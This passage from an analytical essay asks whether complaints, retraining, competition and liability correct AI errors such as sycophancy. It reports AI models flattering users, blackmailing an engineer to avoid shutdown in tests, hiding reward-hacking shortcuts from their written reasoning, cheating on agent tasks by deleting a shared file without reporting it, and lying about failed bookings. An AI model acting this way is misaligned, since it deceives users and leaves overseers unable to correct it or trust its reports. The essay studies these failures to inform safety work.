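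The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm rose during 2025. The researchers can't say why, but one possible explanation they give is that models were making fewer obvious mistakes. Fewer people would then have rated conversations to complain about such mistakes, and subtler problems would have made up a larger share of the conversations that were still rated.

These ratings lack a comparison, but experiments can supply one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports experiments in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it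 again. The harm was a change in users' judgment, which also made them less likely to notice anything wrong.

### When does the user find out?

The errors in these studies differ in when the user can recognise them, and this largely determines what a developer will hear.

| When the user sees the error | Examples | What the developer is likely to hear |
|---|---|---|
| At once | A diet with 500 gallons of vinegar; a chatbot that keeps signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" | A complaint, often within minutes |
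| After acting on it | A booking that doesn't exist; an invented case in a court filing; a message the user regrets | Approval at first, then a complaint if the user comes back |
| Never | A false belief about a relative; a trip abandoned on the chatbot's advice; a good argument missing from a legal brief | Approval or nothing |

The same error can belong in any of the three rows, depending on who receives it. A lawyer who looks up an invented case before filing sees the error at once, while one who doesn't check finds out when the judge writes. A scientist with an invented reference in her paper may never find out. Someone else may still catch an error that the user misses, as the airline's lawyers did with the invented cases that Mata's lawyers cited.

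Complaints give a distorted picture of this mixture. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot makes 1,000 errors, and users notice 600 at once, 300 only after acting on the answer and 100 never. Half the people who notice an error at once press the thumbs-down button. Of those who find out later, one in 20 returns to complain, which is close to the share of harmful drug reactions that reached the authorities in older studies. The developer receives 300 complaints about the first kind of error, 15 about the second and none about the third.

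If the developer then removes every error that users notice immediately, errors fall by 60%, from 1,000 to 400, while complaints fall by 95%, from 315 to 15. Users are much better off, but anyone who judged the product by its complaints would think it had almost no errors.

The size of the last two groups in practice is much harder to estimate, but the December conversations with Claude give a rough clue. About 48 in every 100,000 showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 18 in every 100,000 showed signs that the user had acted against his or her own values. Users tended to rate the first kind of conversation well and to regret the second, which was less than half as common. Both figures are probably too low, because people often act after closing the chat.

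When users don't see an error, someone else has to notice it, and that person needs both the facts and a reason to look. An opponent in a court case has both. When a user talks privately with a chatbot about their marriage, the person best placed to correct the chatbot is the other spouse, who will probably never read the conversation.

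## Does retraining remove the fault or only its visible part?

When developers hear about a fault, they usually retrain the model. They then have to judge whether the retraining worked, normally from the same kind of evidence that revealed the fault. If the complaints stop, the fault may be gone, or it may have changed into one that people don't complain about.

### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail its repair of a GPT-4o update that it withdrew for sycophancy. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded, provisionally, that together they had weakened its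 main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI's update passed nearly every check before release. It did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI also has experts chat with each new model, and some of them said that this one felt "slightly off". They were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the experts' unease and released the update.

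| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completes the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff conclude that the model is misbehaving, and late that night they change its standing instructions to limit the damage |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | It publishes its second and longer account of what went wrong |

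Detection took about three days. A partial repair followed within hours, and the full one within two days. Samsung, by comparison, needed two weeks to recall a phone that caught fire and six more to get rid of it. The OpenAI episode supports the objection on speed. OpenAI also changed its procedures afterwards, adding tests for sycophancy and saying it would block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good.

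A few days is still long enough to reach many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Besides flattering users, the faulty model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The user trial is the part of this episode that most weakens the objection. It was the only check that asked ordinary users for their opinion, and they favoured the faulty model. OpenAI had added user ratings to the training and then used user ratings to decide whether the training had worked, so the trial was unlikely to expose a problem with training on them.

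The fault also appeared suddenly, so people who had used ChatGPT on Wednesday could compare it with the version they got on Friday. If flattery had increased by the same amount in ten small steps over two years, each version would have seemed much like the last, and probably far fewer people would have objected.

Restoring the previous version was an easy repair because that version was better, and OpenAI could do it before it understood the cause. But restoring an earlier version doesn't remove a fault that every earlier version has.

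OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that, as a longer-term repair, it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with errors that people come to regret, such as the messages that Claude's users wished they hadn't sent to their partners. It won't help with errors that people never discover, because someone who believes a comforting falsehood for a year may be satisfied the whole time.

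### The executive's dashboard

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that training on approval damages the process that the objection relies on. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it, and repeat until it works. Wentworth agrees that humanity will probably survive if AI can be made safe this way. But he expects the process to break down, often at the step where people see what goes wrong.

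He illustrates this with a software executive who is worried about errors. The executive pays developers a bonus for any change that reduces the number of error messages on his dashboard, and docks their pay for any change that increases it. The developers soon stop their programs from reporting problems. The software fails silently, so the dashboard looks better but customers are no better off. Over time they are probably worse off, because new problems also go unnoticed.

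Wentworth thinks RLHF resembles the bonus scheme because it rewards whatever looks good to the person checking. It fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see. As with the 1,000 answers, this can happen without anyone hiding anything on purpose.

Wentworth also describes a failure in which nothing is hidden. Someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it and finds that it works as promised. No one thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Retraining the AI on failed tests would not help, because the generator would pass however many tests people ran on it.

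One objection is that companies often reward employees for hiding problems, and the world has survived. Wentworth answers that organisations with twentieth-century abilities would have found it hard to wipe out humanity. So his example of a software company shows why correction might fail, but whether that failure would be catastrophic depends on what AI can do.

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper on "situationally-aware reward hacking", objected to Wentworth's division of the possibilities into worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it doesn't. Training on human feedback fixes some faults and hides others. If trial and error can work to varying degrees, the fixes might make it work well enough for safety. Ngo tended to think they would if developers didn't overuse this training.

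Wentworth replied that such in-between worlds are rare. Customers complain, engineers file bug reports and companies train the reported problems away without help from safety researchers. He thought it would take an unlikely coincidence for this work to fall just short and for extra research on human feedback to close the gap. He also put the chance that trial and error will fail for highly advanced AI close to 1. Ngo pointed out that Wentworth's case relied on Christiano, who considers the danger far less likely than Wentworth does.

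Ngo is right that the answer turns on proportions, and a simple model shows which ones. Suppose retraining makes a set of visible faults disappear from view. It truly removes most of them, but it only hides a share h. Without the retraining, the faults would have stayed in view until engineers found a more thorough repair. If a fault does the same harm per day whether or not anyone can see it, then retraining reduces the total harm when:

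h < time until the thorough repair / time a hidden fault lasts

To take invented figures, if the thorough repair would take a year and hidden faults last ten years, retraining is worthwhile only if it hides fewer than one fault in ten. If the thorough repair would take five weeks, the limit falls to about one in a hundred. The true limit is probably somewhat lower in both cases, because people can take precautions against a fault they know about. So a quick repair that usually removes the fault can still do more harm than good.

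### Google's accidental penalty

Google published a rare measurement of hiding by an AI model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The paper describes a training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which means getting a high score on a task without doing it as intended. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out how a model reached its result.

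The penalty created the same kind of selection that raters apply to answers. If two attempts took the same shortcut and only one mentioned it in the reasoning, that one was more likely to lose points, so training favoured the attempt that left it out.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety report on the model. Words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while features that usually indicate cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

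We can make a rough reconstruction from these figures if we assume that a 26% rise in the signs of cheating means 26% more cheating. The table sets both the initial number of shortcuts and the initial amount of cheating-related wording at 100.

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating-related wording | 100 | 39 | Down 61% |
| Shortcuts the model mentions | 89 | 80 | Down 10% |
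| Shortcuts it doesn't mention | 11 | 46 | About four times as many |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 | Up 26% |

Cheating was getting worse, but a developer could have seen this only by examining the solutions themselves. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, and one who read the reasoning carefully would have found a small improvement.

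In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty, the amount of cheating-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in such wording in the other run, but it isn't evidence that the penalty caused the extra cheating, which might have grown anyway because shortcuts earned high scores. The run was also small, and Google didn't use it for any released model. The company treats the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

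Developers can avoid this mistake by not penalising the model's reasoning, but the general problem is harder to avoid because any penalty for bad answers depends on someone or something recognising them.

### Training for the test

Retraining can also fail by being too narrow, as Anthropic found when it tried to correct a fault in Claude unrelated to flattery. In tests from 2025, researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models did appalling things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), who describe their attempted repairs in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the fault came from a gap in the safety training, which was nearly all ordinary chat, whereas in the tests the model acted by itself with access to tools.

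The researchers first tried the obvious repair. They generated tens of thousands of dilemmas like those in the test and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which it resisted temptation. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The result was even worse when they selected the examples using the model that scored answers in Anthropic's RLHF. They suspect that this scoring model was no better than Claude at judging how to behave in such a situation.

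The next repair worked much better. Researchers had Claude explain its ethical reasons while it resisted, and trained on those explanations. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

Training on dilemmas like the test improved results on the test but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had received some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training examples. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

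Retraining on data that looked less relevant to the test worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice improved behaviour on the test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead of 1%.

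So retraining can correct behavior well beyond the cases that prompted it. But on the original test, the narrow repair and the broad one both scored about 1%. Anthropic could tell them apart only because it had kept other tests out of the training, and a company in a hurry to stop complaints may not do that.

These results come from a company assessing its own models, mostly older and mid-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if the training encouraged it to. Claude's blackmail seems to have come from a gap in its training, whereas approval gaming arises because training rewards it. Good advice about ethics might make a chatbot less inclined to flatter, but if flattery still earned higher scores, further training would push it back toward flattery.

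*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay about whether developers can make advanced AI safe by testing and fixing it, compares the problem to building a cargo ship. The builders can test the ship only on a lake, but it has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They will quickly fix the leaks that show up on the lake. After that, they learn nothing more from the tests, and whether the ship survives depends on how well they understand the difference between a lake and an ocean. The essay adds that AI developers have a bad habit of removing a problem by training on examples of it, and then don't know whether they have removed its source or only taught the model to pass their tests.

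The essay's author accepts that every fault caught must improve the odds a little, but expects the benefit to level off soon and thinks the approach is almost certain to fail for AI that helps to redesign itself.

The comparison is less worrying for today's chatbots, because they are released within weeks and developers can keep repairing them after release, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It applies better to faults that take years to do damage, or that users wouldn't recognise as faults. Releasing the product adds many more users but gives developers hardly any new information about those faults.

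### Has sycophancy declined?

If ordinary correction works, sycophancy should have fallen since OpenAI's embarrassment, and by the company's own measurements it did. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* compared GPT-4o's successor with the latest version of GPT-4o on prompts designed to bring out sycophancy. The successor scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% for those on free accounts and 75% for those who paid.

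That is a large improvement, but the GPT-4o in this comparison was a later version than the one OpenAI withdrew, and it was still nearly three times as sycophantic as its successor. The rollback had undone a sudden increase in sycophancy but left a good deal in place, and what remained drew far less attention.

Some users resisted GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI soon made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because people found it too formal. Internal tests found no rise in sycophancy, according to an announcement quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. The user who started the thread complained that "Great question!" was turning up where it hadn't before.

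The flattery took days to correct, but other faults took longer. In May 2025 OpenAI admitted that it was researching emotional reliance on ChatGPT but didn't test for it before releases. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new tests for it alongside an update launched that October, five months after the rollback. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and reported 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. People share screenshots of absurd flattery, but someone who depends too much on a chatbot has little reason to object to it.

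Measurements across the industry are less encouraging. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including the ones behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Another AI model counted the considerations in each answer that supported or opposed the user's side. Every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. On average, all of them also agreed with and flattered people. Newer models were neither better nor worse than older ones.

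The apparent conflict with OpenAI's figures may arise because the two measured different things. OpenAI wrote prompts to provoke bad answers and counted how many it got. The larger comparison measured the balance of arguments in answers that might otherwise seem sensible. A model could stop calling every idea brilliant and still give four reasons to go ahead and one reason not to. If that happened, developers removed the flattery that annoys people but left the one-sided advice that affects their decisions. The evidence isn't strong enough to establish this, partly because some plans deserve more support than opposition.

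Sycophancy has changed form before. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared ChatGPT-3.5 and an older model with three later ones, including GPT-4o-mini. The later models agreed with users much less often but took a neutral position much more often. Their answers also still varied with the language of the question, especially on subjects such as atheism and abortion. Neutrality is a reasonable response to a moral controversy, but when a question has a correct answer, it can be a way to avoid a complaint without correcting the user.

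### Where does the fault come from?

A repair can remove the cause of a fault only if developers have identified that cause correctly. Recent work on models whose developers publish every stage of training suggests that much sycophancy starts before training on human preferences, which is the obvious place to look for the cause. Preference training can still contribute, as the new thumbs-up signal probably did in the GPT-4o update.

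*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured several kinds of sycophancy at each stage of training in three such model families. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it on example answers, and finally on preferences. The base models already tended to accept the user's framing of a problem. Emotional validation and reluctance to give direct advice jumped during training on example answers. Preference training wasn't the main source of any kind of sycophancy in the study.

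*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model deferred to claims in the question. Base models rarely abandoned a correct answer after the user objected, but every model with later training did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

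These findings don't rule out approval as a partial cause of sycophancy. People choose or write many of the example answers, and they may choose pleasant ones. The open models also probably didn't learn from the thumbs-up ratings of hundreds of millions of users. Shapira and colleagues showed that selection by a reward model can make sycophancy more common on some questions and rarer on others, so the effect could be large on particular topics even if it is small on average.

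Two faults that look the same to a user may need different repairs. A developer who removed the thumbs-up signal would undo whatever it had added, but the chatbot would still defer to claims in the user's question because it learned to do that from ordinary text.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to diagnose such causes by measuring which training pressures make a particular trait more or less common. Developers can then change the pressure itself. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic took part, which suggests that the leading companies don't consider the problem solved.

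### Repairs that reach the cause

| Repair | What it changes | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions | What the model reads before each conversation | Everything it learned in training |
| Restoring an earlier version | The whole model | Faults that the earlier version shares |
| Penalising recognised errors | The score of those errors | Errors that the grader misses, which may become more common |
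| Training on cases like the one that failed | Behaviour in similar cases | The same fault in unfamiliar situations |
| Training on varied examples with good reasons | Behaviour across many situations | Any reward that still favours the fault |
| Deleting what the model learned from recognised cheating | The part of the model that learned it | Unknown for large models |
| Giving the grader better information | Which answers earn a high score | Errors that no available information would reveal |

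The first two repairs treat symptoms, but they are quick, and developers should use them in an emergency. Penalties and test-like training remove a fault if behaving well is the easiest way for the model to improve its score, but hide it if avoiding detection is easier.

When Williams and colleagues filtered out a chatbot's lies about failed bookings, retraining removed only the visible part of the fault, because users still gave the chatbot lower ratings for admitting that a booking had failed.

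Developers may be able to use the cheating they detect without penalising it. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let the model learn from attempts that a monitor flags as cheating, but confine what it learns to one set of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. They delete that set after training. This prevented cheating that the monitor had caught and some it couldn't detect, presumably because both kinds rely on similar learned habits. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, so we don't yet know whether the method would work on a commercial chatbot.

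The most direct repair for approval gaming is to give the grader the information needed to spot a misleading answer. OpenAI's researchers did this with the white lines for the grasping robot, and Chandna and colleagues did it by giving the reward model the full story. An airline could do it by showing customers the error message when a booking fails. An honest answer then becomes the easier way to earn a high score, so further training works against the fault.

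This repair depends on somebody having the information that would expose a bad answer. That information exists when an answer can be checked against a booking log or the text of a story. For advice about whether to leave a job or forgive a brother, it may not exist until years later, and by then the developer will have trained and retired many versions of the model.

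## Do customers reward more truthful AI?

Giving graders better information costs money, because it means hiring experts, allowing graders more time or connecting them to the right records. A developer has a commercial reason to pay for this if the more truthful product sells better. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to avoid AI that keeps making mistakes. But customers can choose the more truthful product only if they can tell which one it is.

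### What buyers can judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge search goods before they pay, but experience goods only by using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. With many car repairs, for example, the owner can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers keep worrying after they have paid.

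A chatbot is part search good, part experience good and part credence good. Buyers can compare prices, speed and supported languages before they subscribe. Code is mostly an experience good, because a user finds out that a program won't run by trying to run it. Advice about a pension, a marriage or a vague pain is often a credence good, because the user may not be able to judge it even afterward. A pain that goes away, for example, might have gone away even if the advice was wrong.

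Competition should therefore reduce errors that customers notice, such as code that fails to run, but not those they miss, such as bad advice that feels right. It can even favour the company whose chatbot makes more errors. For example, if one chatbot made 40 errors in every 1,000 answers and customers noticed them all, while its rival made 60 and customers noticed only 30, customers would see 25% fewer errors from the rival even though it made 50% more.

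*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) studies AI in markets for expert services, starting from a standard economic model. In the usual version, solving a problem is worth 10 to the customer. Half of problems need only cheap work, which costs the seller 2, and the other half need thorough work, which costs 6. Only the seller knows which kind a customer needs. Each customer buys once, and sellers care only about money. Without rules, every seller does the cheap work and charges for the thorough work.

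| Average per customer | No rules | Seller must solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 3 | 5 |
| Cost of the work | 2 | 4 |
| Seller's profit | 1 | 1 |
| Customer's gain after paying | 2 | 5 |

Competition works in the sense that it holds the seller's profit to 1 in both columns. But sellers compete on price, which customers can compare, and without a rule they leave half the problems unsolved. Real sellers are often more honest than this, and a chatbot company wants its customers to come back, but that motive protects customers only from errors they discover. Customers who can't recognise truthfulness won't pay extra for it, so a company that spends heavily on it may lose to one that doesn't.

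### Self-driving cars and social media

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two industries where competition might have led companies to neglect safety. In self-driving cars, the careful company, Waymo, did best. It expanded cautiously, volunteered safety information and had the best record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla, which critics often accuse of using its customers as testers, faces lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, but it isn't yet clear how much its approach will hurt the company.

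Social media companies had less reason to be careful. People blame many social ills on the algorithms that choose what users see, but the companies could apparently neglect safety without losing much revenue. TikTok's success also pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on these algorithms.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference partly to how easily people can trace the harm. When a self-driving car hits someone, everybody knows which company's car it was, and that company's reputation suffers immediately. But nobody can say how much social media contributed to a particular teenager's depression, and researchers still disagree about its effects in general. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards. In the early decades of motoring, people didn't hold car manufacturers responsible for safety.

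Customers were only partly responsible for what happened in self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of Cruise's decline to the loss of its licence, which regulators took away. Four companies are also too few to rule out other explanations, such as that a company with plenty of money can be patient.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. An agent that books flights is like the car, because a missing ticket is clearly the agent's fault. A chatbot that encourages someone's suspicions about her husband is more like social media, because if the marriage ends, nobody can say whether it would have lasted without the chatbot.

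### Tests that let buyers compare

Buyers who can't judge a product themselves can sometimes rely on an expert who has tested it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks them hard factual questions and measures how often they guess when they don't know the answer:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals to answer)

The firm also gives each model a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that a year later Anthropic's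 Claude Fable 5.2 led with 67, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

A model can raise its net score through broader factual knowledge or less guessing. Fable 5.2's lead seems to come mainly from its knowledge. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so a net score of 67 means that it got about 12% wrong. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12 of every 21 questions it didn't answer correctly, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. The firm put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in November 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% in October, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, so a developer can evidently train a leading model to decline to answer instead of guessing.

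Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Compare Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical model that gets 50 questions in 100 right and 2 wrong, and declines to answer the other 48. On net score, where each wrong answer cancels one right answer, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the hypothetical model scores 48. But for someone who can't check the answers, a wrong one might do as much harm as five right ones do good. With that weighting, Fable 5.2 scores 19 and the hypothetical model scores 40.

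The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for a company to improve its score by training on them.

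The two tests measure different kinds of honesty and can rank companies very differently. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models in Gray Swan's test, but it usually guessed when it didn't know the answer to a factual question. Google makes some of the models that guess least and the one that cheated most. A customer who wants the most honest AI has to know which kind of honesty matters for the job.

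### Do the test results affect sales?

There seems to be no good evidence on whether results like these change what people buy. Gray Swan's tracker is too new to have had much effect. Artificial Analysis has been publishing hallucination rates for a year, and the rates of leading models still range from 4% to 59%. Such a wide range would be surprising if many customers chose their chatbot by this measure, although some may reasonably prefer a model that guesses more but also answers more questions correctly.

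Companies seem to think that a reputation for reliability helps them sell. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the most intelligent and best aligned in the world. OpenAI's launch announcement also gave a hallucination rate from the company's own tests. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the rate changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, while the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. The new model's reported advantage therefore grew from about threefold to nearly fivefold within a few hours.

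OpenAI said it had made fixes so that users could make "meaningful comparisons", and the later figures may well have been more accurate. But hardly any customer could have told from using the product whether 4.2% or 2% was right. When companies advertise truthfulness that customers can't check, they have a reason to improve the advertised number, whether or not that makes the product more truthful.

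### The customers who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the old model as a friend, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI's tests had found GPT-5 less sycophantic, so customers had in effect pressed the company to bring back the more sycophantic model.

They may have wanted it for other reasons. People praised GPT-4o's warmth and writing style, and some had built working habits around it. Customers also don't accept unlimited flattery, since many had mocked the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. But a customer who values warmth may not notice when it comes with too much agreement, so a company that competes on warmth can end up selling excessive agreement too.

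OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests and petitions. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because only paying customers could choose it. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Even so, most customers had switched to other models, and those who objected delayed the removal by about six months but couldn't prevent it.

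### Models trained to win customers

Customers can also influence an AI more directly if a company trains it on their choices. El and Zou simulated this. A model wrote two sales pitches for a real product, and 20 simulated customers with different personalities each picked the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning pitches. They did the same with campaign messages for simulated voters and news posts for simulated social media users. They instructed the models to stay truthful in all three settings.

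The table gives results for two small models, Qwen and Llama, after a version of the training that also used the audience's comments.

| Share of messages with false or misleading claims | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 0.9% to 1.3% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Campaign messages | 5.7% to 7.2% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media posts | 1.7% to 4.8% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

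One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another, in a post about a bombing, raised the death toll from 78 to 80. A customer could discover the false claim when the watch case arrived, and might return it. But the simulated customers chose between pitches before anything arrived, so no return could affect the training. Most readers of the post would never discover the error.

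El and Zou also tested the pitches on real people. In 925 comparisons between the trained and untrained versions of Llama, people chose the trained model's pitch 520 times (56%), almost exactly the share the customer simulation had predicted.

This doesn't show that people preferred the lies. At a rate of 2.6%, only about 24 of the trained model's 925 pitches would have misrepresented the product, but the trained model won by 115 choices. Something else about its pitches must have appealed to people. Qwen's results support this, because its sales pitches became less accurate while its sales hardly improved. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. So winning an audience doesn't require dishonesty, but dishonesty still increased in most of these tests, and the customers' choices didn't prevent it.

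### Buyers who check

Businesses are better placed than consumers to reward truthfulness, because they can check many more answers. Suppose one chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong and its rival gets 3% wrong. A consumer who carefully checks 20 answers from the worse chatbot still has a 36% chance of finding no errors. A company that checks 2,000 answers from each should find about 100 errors from the worse chatbot and 60 from its rival, which is enough to tell which is more accurate.

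Checking on this scale can turn a credence good into something closer to an experience good. A person who takes pension advice once may never learn whether it was sound, but a pension company can test a chatbot on thousands of old cases whose outcomes it knows. Specialist tests are also becoming stricter. One that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey covers 120 tasks in 24 areas of law. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A law firm needs roughly that standard to avoid fines for citing invented cases.

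Consumers may benefit when businesses demand accuracy, because developers often use the same underlying model in products for both. If law firms insist on real citations, someone who represents himself in court may get them too. The benefit is likely to be smaller for errors that no business looks for. A law firm has little reason, for example, to test what the model says to someone who asks whether his sister's apology was sincere.

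Businesses also check for what matters to them, which isn't always what matters to the people who use the chatbot. A shop that uses AI to sell watch cases will count its sales and returns. If a false claim about silicone brings in more sales than it loses through returns, careful checking will lead the shop to choose the misleading model. The developer will still have a satisfied customer, because its customer is the shop rather than the people who bought the cases.

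## Can courts and regulators act on errors nobody planned?

Someone who buys a watch case because a chatbot wrongly called it silicone may have a legal claim against the shop or the chatbot's developer, even though she isn't the developer's customer. Hardly anyone would sue over a watch case, but she might sue if a similar error put her in hospital. Neither company could then avoid liability by proving that nobody meant to mislead her.

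### Why intent matters so little

In most American states, people can sue the maker of a product that injured them under strict liability. They have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the maker was careless or malicious. The maker can be liable without even knowing about the defect, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot. People can also sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, which doesn't require intent either.

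A company can be liable for a chatbot's error even if nobody intended it, as a small Canadian case shows. An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. California has since barred a similar defense by law. AB 316, described in MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, stops developers from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

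An outline by George Mason University (2026) divides product defects into manufacturing faults, design faults and missing or ineffective warnings. The badly welded batteries in Samsung's replacement phones had a manufacturing fault. Unplanned approval gaming would normally be a design fault, since every copy of the model shares it. Courts commonly ask whether a design was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect, or whether the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, it already had an alternative, the previous version. A plaintiff could also point to a rival's model that makes the same error far less often, so honesty tests may matter in court even if customers ignore them.

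Claims that a company failed to warn people are less useful against hidden errors. In an April 2026 ruling reported by the Daily Journal, a federal judge noted that such claims depend on the specific risks known to the defendant. A company can't warn people about a fault that nobody has recognised, and it may have a slight reason not to look for one. It wouldn't have that reason under strict liability for the design.

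Causation is probably the biggest obstacle. The plaintiff usually has to show that the defect more likely than not caused her injury. If the only evidence is statistical, the calculation is:

share of injuries caused by the product = (rate with the product − rate without it) / rate with the product

Vioxx multiplied the rate of heart attacks by about 2.3, so it caused about 57% of the heart attacks among people who took it. Suppose a chatbot's advice raises the number of people who suffer some injury from 10 to 15 in every 100,000. It has caused a third of the injuries, but each of the 15 victims would probably have been injured anyway, so none of them can win on statistics alone and the company pays nothing. If the number rises from 10 to 25, the chatbot has caused 60% of the injuries and all 25 victims might win, in which case the company would also pay for the 10 injuries that would have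 happened anyway.

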